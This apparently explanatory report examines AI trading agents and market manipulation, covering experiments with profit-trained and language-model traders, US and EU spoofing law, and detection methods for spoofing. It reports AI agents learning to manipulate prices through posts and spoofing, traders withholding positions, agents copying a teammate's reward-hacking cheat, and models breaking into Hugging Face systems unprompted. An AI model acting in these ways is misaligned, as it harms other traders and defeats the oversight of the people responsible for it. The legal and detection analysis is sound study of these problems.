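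The information wasn't worth much. When the learning trader was absent, the reader made an average of $11 a day by trading on the feed and lost money on five of the nine securities. It kept using the feed because it could not learn. Byrd suggests replacing it with a program that can learn, to find out how much manipulation it takes before readers ignore the feed.

### What the posts earned

The table gives average daily results in dollars across the nine securities. Each day's trading lasted an hour.

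| | Learning trader | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Each without the other | 518 | 11 |
| Together, trader silent | 533 | −17 |
| Together, trader posting | 803 | −20 |

Posting raised the trader's profit by half, with increases in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the trader learned to use its tone to push the reader into trades that helped the trader. The obvious way to do this would be to post cheerfully before selling and gloomily before buying. The evidence that the trader did so is the extra profit, since Byrd does not report which tones it chose at which moments.

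That profit is hard to trace to the reader. The trader gained $270 a day from posting, while the reader lost only about $2 more. Nearly all the extra money must have come from the recorded orders, which cannot react to a post. The reader's purchases could have raised the price before the trader sold to recorded buyers, but they would have had to raise it considerably. The trader also wrote only about two posts a minute, in a feed that had at least a hundred from other authors. Its posts would seldom have changed the reader's decision unless the reader was especially likely to see them.

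The $270 increase could also be due to chance. Results varied so much that, if the trials were independent, the increase would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. Both experiments used the same five days, so comparing them day by day might be more convincing. A better control would be a trader whose posts had a random tone. If it also earned about $800, learning to choose the tone would not explain the increase.

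Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of orders the trader had trained on. Without the reader, the trader averaged only $20 on a later half-hour of the same day, so it had learned little that carried over. The experiment makes it plausible that a profit-seeking program would learn to manipulate through posts, but it is weaker evidence than Byrd's spoofing experiment, which recorded the agent's orders and cancellations.

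### Language models as readers

Language-model traders can also read posts, and they don't have to follow a fixed rule. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 language-model traders in groups of ten for seven days in October 2026. Each trader had its own simulated account and traded at live market prices, and most groups could share posts or notes. A queue that changed every morning determined whether one trader could see another's latest post before acting.

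Seeing the post made a trader about 7 percentage points more likely to reuse an eight-word phrase from it. It had no detectable effect on that morning's trades, though an effect of up to about 9 percentage points can't be ruled out. But over one to four days, some trading rules spread through whole groups. The instructions described other traders' messages as untrusted, which may have reduced the messages' influence.

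False information could still spread. One trader reported a seven-month-old attack in Kuwait as new, and two others adopted the report within minutes. A fourth checked it and published a correction. The first trader received the correction the next day but kept describing the attack as new in its notes. Nobody had tried to mislead anyone. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studies deliberate deception through fabricated posts aimed at language-model traders, but its test does not model how their trades would move prices.

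The traders' incentives affected what they disclosed. When Fayaz and colleagues scored traders running on Claude Opus 5.5 against the rest of their group, none of the traders' first 40 posts described the author's holdings. On a board where the group shared one score, 43 of 63 posts did. This fits the theory of cheap talk, in which people can be more informative when they share interests. But withholding a position is different from lying about it, and the simulated orders could not move prices, so a false post could not have produced a pump-and-dump profit.

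### Bubbles among language models

Language models also read prices. Ouyang and Sui placed twenty copies of the same model in a market for a single stock and repeated the experiment with fourteen models. Each trader began with 100 units of cash and four shares. After three practice rounds, they traded for twenty rounds. Each round, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, an average of 0.7. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14.

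The share was therefore worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout, the price at which it earned the same 5% as cash. The traders' instructions included this. In each round the traders wrote down their plans, forecast future prices and submitted orders, and an auction set one price for all trades.

The traders nevertheless expected recent price rises to continue. Across all the models, a 10% rise in the latest round was associated with a forecast return 4.4 percentage points higher over the next ten rounds. For a similar rise two rounds earlier, the difference was only 1.2 points. On average, prices climbed above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back.

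There are large differences between models that the averages don't show. The table shows some of the markets in which every trader used the same model. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared difference between the price and 14.

| Model | Typical pricing error |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 |
| Grok 3 | 1.8 |
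| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 |

Six of the fourteen models had typical errors of 0.6 or less, so not all language models produce bubbles. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Some traders seemed to know that they were buying an overpriced share. Ouyang and Sui had another language model score the traders' written reasoning from 0 to 1 for various motives. When the price was above 14, the score for buying an overpriced share to resell it was 0.21 higher and the score for chasing momentum 0.18 higher. Instructing traders to chase price trends raised the average price from about 17 to 22, and instructing them to focus on the share's value lowered it to about 15.

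### Could a manipulator exploit them?

A trader that expects a price rise to continue seems easy to exploit by buying to start one, though if the trader buys in order to resell, it may sell before the manipulator does. Such a trader resembles both the trend followers that Eva and Farid exploited and Eva and Farid themselves.

The average response also looks weak. Two of Ouyang and Sui's estimates, taken together, imply that a 10% price rise raises the forecast by 4.4 points, and that a forecast that much higher goes with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of being a net buyer. This crude calculation pools models with large bubbles and models with none, so traders using GPT-4o Mini could respond much more strongly than the average.

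Ouyang and Sui did not include a manipulator. Researchers could test this directly by replacing one trader with a program trained for profit and comparing what it earned from Llama 3.1 traders and from DeepSeek V3 traders. The program would need extra cash, because 100 units buy only seven of the market's eighty shares at a price of 14.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) varied the starting price in a market with three language-model traders. Each trader had private clues about whether a contract would pay 1 or 0, and the price began at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 regardless of the truth. The starting price had no detectable effect on average, but it did have one in the hardest version, where traders had to reason through several layers of what the others knew. A misleading price may therefore do more harm when traders cannot easily work out the true value themselves.

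Language models can also correct prices. In the market simulated in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Claude and Gemini models bought when the price was below the value and sold when it was above. The price stayed closer to the value as more of these models replaced random traders. Traders like these would make a bubble more expensive to start.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, simulated a pump-and-dump among ten language-model traders. They told one trader to launch a token, recruit a promoter and plan its exit, and told the small investors to rely on confident posts and momentum. The experiment shows how such a scheme can develop, but Li and colleagues state that it does not test whether a model would invent one without being told to. An outsider could also exploit an agent without misleading it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) warns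 that an agent's order may be the only one on display in a rarely traded options contract, so if the agent follows fixed rules, others could learn its habits and trade against it.

### Misleading orders that nobody requested

No experiment published in 2026 appears to show language-model traders spoofing without being told to. In the closest test, *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ordinary trading tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions, either buying a set quantity cheaply or acting as market makers. No session triggered an alert for spoofing or layering. The only alerts were for traders whose new orders matched their own waiting orders.

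Large orders could move prices in some of these sessions, so misleading ones might have been useful. But the models made only one decision a minute for twelve minutes, and nobody trained them on their trading profits. Byrd's spoofing agent trained on its profits for ten simulated days. The results of Nandi and colleagues are evidence that these models don't readily spoof when given an ordinary task, but they don't show what the models would learn if trained with profit as the reward.

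*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, and found that some of them submitted orders that broke trading rules. Its simulation sets prices in advance and has no order book, so a false order could not mislead other traders or earn anything.

If one trading program discovered a profitable trick, others might copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The cheating was on programming tasks and did not involve costly signals, and one of the models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat.

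## Manipulation law and the requirement of intent

If a program like Byrd's spoofed on a real exchange, its owner could truthfully say they hadn't planned it. In the United States that might be a good defence, because the law defines spoofing by intent. Under European Union law, the first question is how the orders affect other traders, and intent matters mainly in deciding whether the conduct is a crime.

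### Two definitions

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on futures trading, has prohibited spoofing by name since 2010 and defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The test is therefore the trader's intent when placing the order, not whether the order misled anyone.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the Act, concluded in its 2013 guidance that reckless trading doesn't meet this definition of spoofing. Recklessness means taking an obvious and serious risk without meaning to cause the harm. The spoofing prohibition mentions only intent, while the neighbouring prohibition on disorderly trading just before a market closes expressly includes reckless conduct. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also show that the trader broke the rule knowingly.

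The main US rule against fraud and manipulation in shares requires scienter, a guilty state of mind. The Supreme Court described it in 1976 as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and most appeal courts also accept recklessness. The CFTC's similar anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, covers reckless manipulation in futures. A regulator that cannot prove spoofing may therefore still have a case, but it has to prove that some person was at least reckless.

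By contrast, under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, in force since 2016, an order is manipulation if it "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or if it holds a price at an abnormal or artificial level. The article expressly includes cancelled orders and algorithmic strategies, and this part of the definition does not refer to the trader's intent.

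Intent still matters for penalties. The maximum fine that national regulators can impose on a firm must be at least €15 million or 15% of its yearly turnover, and regulators consider the firm's degree of responsibility when setting the amount. Some countries also require fault before imposing any fine. German law, for example, punishes manipulation that is intentional or grossly careless. A separate EU directive requires countries to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional.

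Under a test of effects, a trader can be penalised for market abuse he did not realise he was committing. Paul Walter, a bond trader in London, posted high bids for Dutch government bonds in 2014. Other traders' algorithms followed his bids upwards, and he then sold to them and cancelled his own bid. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, fined him £60,090 under an older law with a similar test, finding that he had been negligent in not realising that this was market abuse. But Walter chose each bid himself, whereas no person chooses the bids of a program that teaches itself to trade.

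### How prosecutors proved intent

Michael Coscia was the first person a US jury convicted of spoofing. In 2011 he traded futures with two programs that placed a small order on one side of the book and large orders on the other. The programs cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, as soon as one was partly filled, or once the small order had traded. He made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks.

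The programmer who wrote the software testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act like a "decoy". The trading records were consistent with this testimony, since about 36% of his small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange filled but only 0.08% of his large ones. The jury convicted him in 2015 and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The FCA had already fined him about $900,000 for using the same strategy on a London exchange.

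On appeal, Coscia argued that the definition of spoofing was too vague because traders routinely place orders with instructions to cancel them under certain conditions. The appeals court replied that honest traders cancel because something happens after they place the order, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to fill. His programs also cancelled orders under set conditions, but those conditions left the large orders almost no chance of filling.

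Navinder Sarao, who traded US stock-index futures from his parents' house in London, left evidence of his intent in his own messages. According to prosecutors, he asked a software company for a function that would cancel an order if the market came close to it. He also complained in an email that other traders kept filling his spoof orders, which was costing him a lot of money. He was describing fill risk, which he wanted the software to remove. He pleaded guilty in 2016, so no jury had to decide what the messages meant.

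Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer who built software for Sarao, did go to trial. His program kept an order at the back of the queue, where it was least likely to fill. He argued that he had built what a customer asked for without knowing that the customer would use it to spoof. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy in 2019, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.

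A self-taught program would leave only the trading records from this evidence. The records of Byrd's agent would also show many cancelled orders on one side and sales on the other. But its design documents would list six ordinary commands and a reward for profit, and its programmer could testify that nobody had asked for a decoy.

A language model might leave written reasoning that resembles Sarao's emails. Brunnermeier (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that such reasoning is another output of the model and may not describe what caused the action. He calls an AI agent's reports about itself cheap talk. A log showing a plan to cancel an order before it filled would still be useful evidence against the program's owner, particularly if the owner had read it, but a log full of innocent reasons would prove much less.

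### One program in Chicago and Frankfurt

In a hypothetical case, Grace, a programmer at a software company, builds a trading program that learns from its profits. Hugo, a trader at the firm Ilex, runs it on futures exchanges in Chicago and Frankfurt. In March the program learns to use Ana's trick with the false buy order, and nobody at either company notices. On 3 April one of the exchanges asks Ilex about the pattern. Hugo checks the records, sees what the program is doing, and leaves it running for two more weeks because it is making money.

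In Chicago, the case would go roughly like this:

1. The CFTC needs a person who intended to cancel the orders. In March, Grace has never seen them and Hugo doesn't know that they exist. The program's behaviour might meet a behavioural definition of intention like the one that Sahbane and colleagues use, but the Act applies to persons, and courts have looked for intent in the people behind a program.
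2. The CFTC could try Rule 180.1 and argue that Grace or Hugo was reckless. It would have to show that the danger was obvious. This becomes easier as more experiments show profit-seeking agents learning to spoof, at least against a defendant who had reason to know of them.
3. From 3 April, Hugo knows that the program enters large orders and cancels them once it has sold. A jury could infer that he intended this, since he could have stopped it and chose not to.
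4. Ilex is responsible for what Hugo does at work. In a 1986 decision that The Risk Desk (2016) quotes, a federal appeal court held that the Act makes firms strictly liable for their agents. This means that Ilex would be liable for Hugo's conduct in April even if its managers had known nothing about it.

Strict liability helps much less with the March trades. It transfers an employee's violation to the employer, and if no employee had the necessary intent, there may be no violation to transfer. A regulator might argue that the program is Ilex's agent, but even if a court accepted that, it would still have to find that the program intended to cancel.

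Ilex might still be liable for poor supervision in March, even if it is not liable for manipulation. Firms registered with the CFTC must supervise their trading diligently, and the CFTC can punish a failure to do so without proving any other offence. If Ilex let a learning program trade for a month without looking at its orders, it may have broken this rule. The rule does not apply to traders who do not need to register.

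In Frankfurt, the steps are different:

1. The regulator asks whether the orders gave misleading signals or were likely to. The answer is probably yes, in March as well as in April, since other traders took the orders for real demand and bought.
2. Ilex can escape only by showing that it had legitimate reasons and that its orders followed a practice the national regulator has formally accepted. Regulators have accepted few of these, mostly arrangements in which a company pays a broker to keep its shares easy to trade.
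3. Ilex placed the orders, so the breach is Ilex's. Article 12 also extends, under national law, to individuals who take part in a firm's decision to carry out the activity. It is unclear whether Hugo decided to place misleading orders when he switched the program on in March. In April he decided to let them continue.
4. For an ordinary fine, Ilex can argue that it was not at fault in March, and its success will depend on national law and on how carefully it supervised the program. A criminal court would need intent, so it would concentrate on Hugo's two weeks in April.

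Grace is the hardest to hold liable under either system. She placed no orders, and Thakkar's case shows how difficult it is to convict a program's builder even when the customer plainly wanted to spoof. The case against her would be stronger if she had seen the program spoof in testing and sold it anyway.

The timing also gives Ilex a bad incentive in Chicago to avoid looking at the orders, because nobody has the intent that spoofing requires while they go unexamined. US courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if a person believed there was probably something to find and took steps to avoid finding it. Hugo would not meet that test in March just by being busy or uninterested.

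Programs can mislead other traders in ways that fit these rules less neatly than Ana's trick does. The table shows roughly how each system would treat some of them.

| Conduct | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A large order whose owner would welcome a small fill | Hard to call spoofing if the owner really wanted to trade | Manipulation if the size gives a misleading signal of demand |
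| Real purchases that start a trend | Not spoofing, because nobody cancels an order; other manipulation rules require intent or recklessness | Manipulation if the purchases mislead others or make the price artificial |
| Real purchases that raise a benchmark | As above | Article 12 also covers manipulating a benchmark's calculation |
| False praise of a share before selling it | Fraud if someone acted with scienter | Manipulation if the sender knew, or ought to have known, that the praise was false |

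The large order in the table's first row is the round-trip trade that Cartea and colleagues found to be the best strategy in their model. A program that learned this strategy would accept the purchase, so a US regulator would have trouble showing an intent to cancel even if the program were a person. The praise is relevant to agents such as Byrd's trader, which chose the tone of its posts. Under the EU's "ought to have known" standard, a court can ask what the firm should have discovered about its own software.

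### Should effects be enough?

One argument for changing US law is that someone who bought at 10.02 because of a false order loses the same two cents whether a person planned the order or a program learned to place it. Another is that if only planned spoofing is illegal, firms that let software find its own strategies keep profits that Coscia had to give up.

The lawyer Yavar Bathaee made a broader version of this argument in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018). Tests of intent assume that a court can infer somebody's purpose from conduct. When a program finds its own strategy and nobody can explain how, its conduct reveals little about what its owner wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had broken into part of the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test, although no person had instructed them to. Joseph Hall raises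 the same problem for securities law in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asking what could replace scienter if something similar happened in a market and no person was behind it.

One answer is to hold a firm liable whenever its orders mislead the market, whatever it intended. Firms would then have a reason to look for spoofing in their own programs, since ignorance would no longer protect them. Brunnermeier suggests something similar for collusion between AI traders. These traders may leave no messages and no intent that anyone can interpret, so he says the law could base liability on outcomes and make firms prove their innocence. He doesn't propose the same rule for spoofing, though the problem of proof is much the same.

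The main objection, as with cancellation fees, is that honest market makers would pay too. Suppose a market maker bids 10.00 and offers to sell at 10.02, and somebody buys from it. The purchase may mean the price is about to rise, and the market maker has just sold shares it may want to replace. It therefore cancels its bid at 10.00 and enters a new one at 10.01. The exchange's records show a sale followed at once by the cancellation of a buy order, as they do for Ana's trick.

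If the law punished that pattern, market makers would probably place smaller orders or widen the gap between their buying and selling prices.

Supporters of liability for effects can reply that a cancelled order is not necessarily misleading, and that market makers still do business under the EU's rules. But the European experience is weaker evidence than it looks, because the EU's official list of manipulative practices describes spoofing as placing orders with no intention of executing them. Regulators therefore still use intent to recognise spoofing, even though the EU's definition of manipulation leaves it out. Intent is hard to avoid here, because an order to buy is false only if its owner doesn't want to buy.

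For a program, a court could replace that question with whether the order would have looked profitable enough to place if nobody had reacted to it. The market maker's bid passes this test because it earns money when somebody sells to it, while Ana's false order fails. The court could apply the test without a theory of the program's mind and without penalizing ordinary cancellation. But it would need access to the program and a good simulation of the market, and the two sides' experts would argue about both.

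### Negligence and supervision

A negligence rule would make a firm liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for this in 1947. A precaution is required if

B < P × L,

where B is its cost, P is the probability of the harm that it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose that checking a program's orders every day costs Ilex $50,000 a year. Without the checks there is a 4% chance that the program will learn to spoof and do $5 million of damage, and with them the chance is 1%. The checks prevent an expected loss of $150,000, so Ilex is negligent if it doesn't make them.

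The probability P is the weak point. Byrd's profit-trained agent learned to spoof and Nandi and colleagues' language models did not, but neither result gives a value of P for a real market. A court could reasonably expect more care from a firm that rewards a program for profit and lets it place and cancel large orders than from one that uses an ordinary language model to buy a fixed number of shares.

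A negligence standard also better protects honest market makers, who could defend themselves by showing that they had tested and monitored their programs. But it would leave some victims with nothing. If Ilex took every precaution a careful firm would take and its program still learned to spoof, the buyers would bear the loss, and Ilex would keep its profit unless the law separately required it to return it.

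Bathaee prefers a sliding scale to strict liability, which he thinks would discourage smaller developers. Liability would still depend on intent when people closely supervise a program they understand, but when they let an opaque program act alone, it would depend on whether using it that way was reasonable. Under this approach, Hugo could not defend himself by saying he had not been watching.

Another proposal is to require a person's approval for large or unusual trades, so that somebody is always responsible. Brunnermeier warns that people who get too many requests approve them all without reading them, and that a person who approves a trade nobody can understand takes the blame without gaining any control. Spoofing adds another difficulty, because no single order amounts to spoofing.

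Whichever rule applies, a fine affects what a program learns only if it enters the program's reward. In Martínez-Miranda and colleagues' grid, a fine stopped spoofing because it reduced the reward for every spoofing step. A penalty that Ilex pays two years later doesn't change the estimates in the program's table. It works only if it leads Ilex's managers to retrain the program, restrict its orders or watch it more closely.

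### Officials in late 2026

The US CFTC (2026) announced a series of public roundtables on new financial technology, starting with one on AI on 28 October. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026), one of its two sessions was about which CFTC requirements might apply when an agent trades on somebody's behalf, but the agenda announced no decision.

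At the forum, CFTC chairman Michael Selig asked who is accountable for software that trades cryptocurrency for its users. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) describes his example, a refrigerator that invests its owner's Ether. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views. He has also indicated that the agency may write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice, according to *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. They could set duties for firms that use such agents, but the agency could not remove the word "intent" from the definition of spoofing, because Congress put it there.

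Britain kept the EU's definition of manipulation after leaving the union. The FCA handles manipulation cases there, while the Bank of England, which focuses on the stability of the financial system, has been more openly worried about AI in markets. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's assessment that month considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

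The Bank's officials have been fairly consistent about responsibility. In a 2024 speech, Hall warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if their AI systems caused trouble, as Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that a human must be accountable for the model, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (2026). But she also said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically check every action, as quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Together, these statements point towards a duty to supervise, under which a named person answers for a program even though that person cannot realistically check every order it places.

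Brunnermeier's paper, presented in August, is academic work and not an official position, and it goes further than the regulators in looking for remedies outside the courts. He notes that AI traders could manipulate prices "without communication or explicit intent", citing Dou, Goldstein and Ji's speculators, and he doubts that supervisors will be able to understand such strategies. He therefore recommends separate trading venues for people and fast AI traders, so that if one fails, the other keeps working. For collusion, he suggests auctions at random times and less detailed public data, which would make it harder for programs to detect which traders had stopped colluding.

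### Has it happened yet?

There appears to be no official count of trading programs that learn their own strategies. Machine learning is common, but the high-frequency firms in the Dutch regulator's survey used it to predict prices, and a program that predicts prices need not choose its own orders. Selig said the CFTC was already meeting firms that want to build AI models into trading advice and exchange software. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, reported that human traders at large investment firms still considered agents that do their whole job "a long way off" in November 2026. Their view covers one part of the industry, and they have an obvious interest in the answer.

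No publicly known enforcement case appears to involve a manipulative strategy that a program taught itself. Coscia and Sarao specified what they wanted, and Walter entered his own bids. The lack of such cases is only weak evidence that self-taught manipulation hasn't occurred, because under the US definition investigators look for a person with a plan and may drop a case when they don't find one. A firm that settles also has little reason to explain how its program arrived at its orders. An outsider who sees a pattern of cancelled orders may not be able to tell whether someone designed the program to spoof or the program learned to.

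## Detecting manipulation that nobody intended

Investigators often don't need to know anyone's intent to find out whether a program's orders misled other traders. They can search order records for suspicious patterns, such as a large order that its owner cancels just after trading on the other side of the book. They can also estimate how the orders affected prices and the program's other trades. Before releasing a program, a firm can check whether manipulation would be profitable in the market where the program will trade.

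None of these methods establishes the intent that US law requires for spoofing, but an alarm can make a firm aware of what its agent is doing, as the exchange's question to Ilex did.

### Reading the order records

Ana's trick creates a recognisable pattern if she repeats it every day. Her large orders will almost never fill, and her small ones often will.

A single cancellation after a sale can be innocent, and for a market maker it usually is. Repeated cancellations and lopsided fill rates are stronger evidence of manipulation, as they were in Coscia's trial. To see these patterns, an investigator has to know which orders came from the same account. Exchanges and regulators can find this out, but most public data feeds don't identify traders.

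A program that teaches itself may also show a different trading pattern. The round-trip manipulator in Cartea and colleagues' model can let its large orders fill. Its fill rates would look much like an ordinary market maker's, so a search for Ana's pattern could miss it. However, Hammond, Chan and colleagues report in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that spoofing adapted to avoid detection also became less effective.

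### When spoofing is rare

Byrd's best detector raised 36 false alarms in about 505,000 honest sequences and missed only one spoofing sequence. But 3.2% of Byrd's sequences came from a spoofer, and the share in a real market is probably far lower.

The share of alarms that are right is

s × d / [s × d + (1 − s) × f],

where s is the share of sequences that are spoofing, d is the share of spoofing that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest sequences that it flags. Here d is almost 1 and f is 36/505,000, or about 7 in 100,000. The table applies these rates to ten million sequences.

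| Spoofing sequences | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 320,000 | 690 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 712 | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 713 | 58% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 713 | 12% |

The detector is equally good in every row. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the sequences are honest in each case, but the number of spoofing sequences keeps falling.

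An alarm that is right 58% of the time justifies looking at a trader's records, but it is weak grounds for a fine. Investigators can get better evidence by counting alarms per trader. At Byrd's rate, an honest trader gets one false alarm in about 14,000 sequences, or about seven in 100,000. Seventy would be hard to explain by chance if false alarms fell evenly on everyone, but they probably don't. A market maker whose normal business resembles spoofing could trigger dozens, so investigators would need to compare it with other market makers.

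### From a simulated market to a real one

These calculations assume that the detector works as well on real orders as on simulated ones. If one sequence in 10,000 is spoofing and the detector flags ten times as many honest sequences as in simulation, only 12% of its alarms would be correct. If it also caught only 70% of the spoofing, 9% would be. Byrd's simulation contained no market makers, so it is quite possible that false alarms would be much more common on real orders.

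Veryzhenko, Nasrallah and Garcia, in *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques*, developed a detector in a simulation and applied it to a real exchange. Their artificial market had 1,000 traders who traded on the share's value, 100 who traded on buying and selling pressure, and one spoofer who spoofed about five times a day. The detector compares each new order with about 2.1 million labelled orders from the simulation, finds the three most similar, and gives the new order the label most of them have.

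On simulated orders, it caught 98.6% of the spoofing and flagged about six honest orders in a million. The researchers then ran it on trading in Air France-KLM shares in Paris in June 2016, where it flagged 39 of 1,499,445 orders.

Nobody knows how many of the 39 flagged orders were spoofing, because the real orders have no labels. About nine would be false alarms if the rate from the simulation held, but all 39 could be if the true rate were a little over four times higher. Spoofing orders made up 0.4% of the simulated data, while flagged orders made up 0.0026% of the real data. This might mean that there was little spoofing in Air France-KLM or that real spoofers don't behave like the simulated one.

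Another reason for doubt is that the detector's inputs don't show whether an order's owner cancelled it or traded on the other side. The inputs are the order's price, size, type and side, and the gap between the best buy and sell prices at the time. The detector has therefore learned what the simulated spoofer's orders looked like on arrival. They were large and far from the current price, and a patient investor's order can look the same.

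Veryzhenko and colleagues suggest repeatedly retraining the detector on the real orders it has labelled. That would make its training data more realistic, but it could also reinforce its errors, since the data would include every spoofing order it missed as an example of honest trading.

### Running the market without the order

An investigator can simulate the market with and without an order to estimate its effect, as Wang and Wellman did for their spoofer, instead of asking whether the order resembles spoofing.

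Measuring the order's effect requires a simulation whose traders respond to the order book roughly as real ones do, because deleting the order from a historical record would still leave the purchases of everyone who reacted to it. Any error in how the simulated traders respond becomes an error in the measured effect.

A large honest order also moves prices, so moving prices doesn't by itself make an order false. A court might check whether the order would have made money if nobody had reacted to it. To do the same, the exchange needs a third run in which the other traders behave as if the order weren't there. The table gives Ana's expected gain in dollars, using the earlier figures of 20 for the better sale and 3 for the risk of a fill. The figures for a sincere buyer are invented.

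| Simulation | Ana | Sincere buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Large order, others react | 17 | 60 |
| Large order, others don't react | −3 | 100 |
| No large order | 0 | 0 |

Ana needs other people to buy in response, but the sincere buyer would be better off if they didn't, because their purchases raise the price before the buyer has finished. This is why investors who want a lot of shares often try to hide how many they want.

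The round-trip manipulator passes this test because its large order would make money even if nobody reacted. For such a program, the exchange should instead test whether the order's extra size adds profit only when others react to it.

### Scoring every order on a cryptocurrency exchange

Fabre and Challet use a statistical model of the market that scores an order in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, whereas simulating the whole market for each suspicious order would be slow. They studied Bitcoin and Ether trading on Coinbase, a large US cryptocurrency exchange, using records of every order's time, size and price but not its owner.

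The model keeps running totals of recent orders. A limit order of size v, placed t seconds ago at a distance δ from the midpoint between the best prices, adds

v × e^(−βt) × e^(−ηδ)

to a total. A high β makes the total forget old orders quickly, and a high η makes it ignore orders far from the current price. The researchers use three values of β, with memories of roughly a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of a second, and four values of η. With separate totals for buying and selling, that makes 24 numbers. Six similar totals for market orders and the current spread bring the inputs to 31.

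A small neural network turns the inputs into a probability distribution for the price change over the next second, described by its centre, width and skew. The researchers trained it on a million orders, adjusting it to give the highest probability to the price changes that followed. They used another million to decide when to stop training.

They then added an imaginary order to the inputs and measured how the forecast changed. Large buy orders raised the expected price and large sell orders lowered it. The effect was strongest for orders of at least $50,000 placed within a few basis points of the best price (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). It weakened with distance, but orders away from the best price still changed the forecast. Orders for Bitcoin also changed the forecast for Ether, and did so more clearly than orders for Ether changed the forecast for Bitcoin, so a spoofer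 might place a false order for one and trade the other. The estimate for each combination of size and distance is an average over only ten moments in the market.

The network also learned from orders that people placed for their own reasons. If large buyers often have information that others lack, prices will rise after their orders even when nobody reacts to the orders. The forecast may therefore overstate how much a false order of the same size would move the price.

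### Would this order have paid a spoofer?

Fabre and Challet take each order that somebody placed and calculate whether a spoofer would have profited from it. Tao and colleagues (2022) had earlier searched instead for the best false order, and detected spoofing by assuming that spoofers choose it.

For a buy order, they imagine that its owner also wants to sell $100 of Bitcoin at the best offer within one second. If the small order doesn't fill, the owner sells at the market price and pays the exchange a fee of five basis points. If the large order fills, the owner must resell what it bought and pay the fee on that too. The score is

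expected gain = expected cost of selling without the large order − expected cost of selling with it.

The price forecast supplies all the probabilities. An order counts as suspicious if the expected gain is positive and the order is worth at least $4,500, about twice the average size.

Suppose an agent places a large false order to help its small order fill. Filling the small order saves a five-cent fee, so if the false order raises the chance of that by ten percentage points, it is worth half a cent. If the false order is for $4,500 and it fills, the fee for reselling is $2.25. Ignoring the spread and any further price move, the false order is profitable only if its chance of filling is below about 1 in 450.

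The researchers scored 88 million orders from four days in December 2024, of which 8.6 million were large. About 31% of the large orders were suspicious. Without the size threshold, 7% of all orders were suspicious.

| Large orders | Suspicious | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | $25,291 | $15,980 |
| Average distance from the best price, basis points | 7.45 | 4.06 |
| Average price move in the order's direction over the next second, basis points | 0.15 | 0.05 |
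| Share placed at the best price | 0% | 4.2% |

The 31% is the share of large orders that could have helped a spoofer, so the share that spoofers placed could be much smaller. The score doesn't depend on whether an order's owner had anything to sell or cancelled the order, and nobody could check this without account names.

Some examples look like spoofing. Suspicious orders arrived in bursts, in similar round amounts and at several prices, and trades on the other side followed. One trader probably placed each burst. But the researchers chose these examples, and they acknowledge that market makers also place orders at several prices at once.

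They take the larger price moves after suspicious orders as support for the method. Those moves suggest that the price forecasts are informative, since the score is higher for orders that the model predicts will move the price. But the moves are not evidence that the orders were false, because prices also move after honest orders from well-informed traders.

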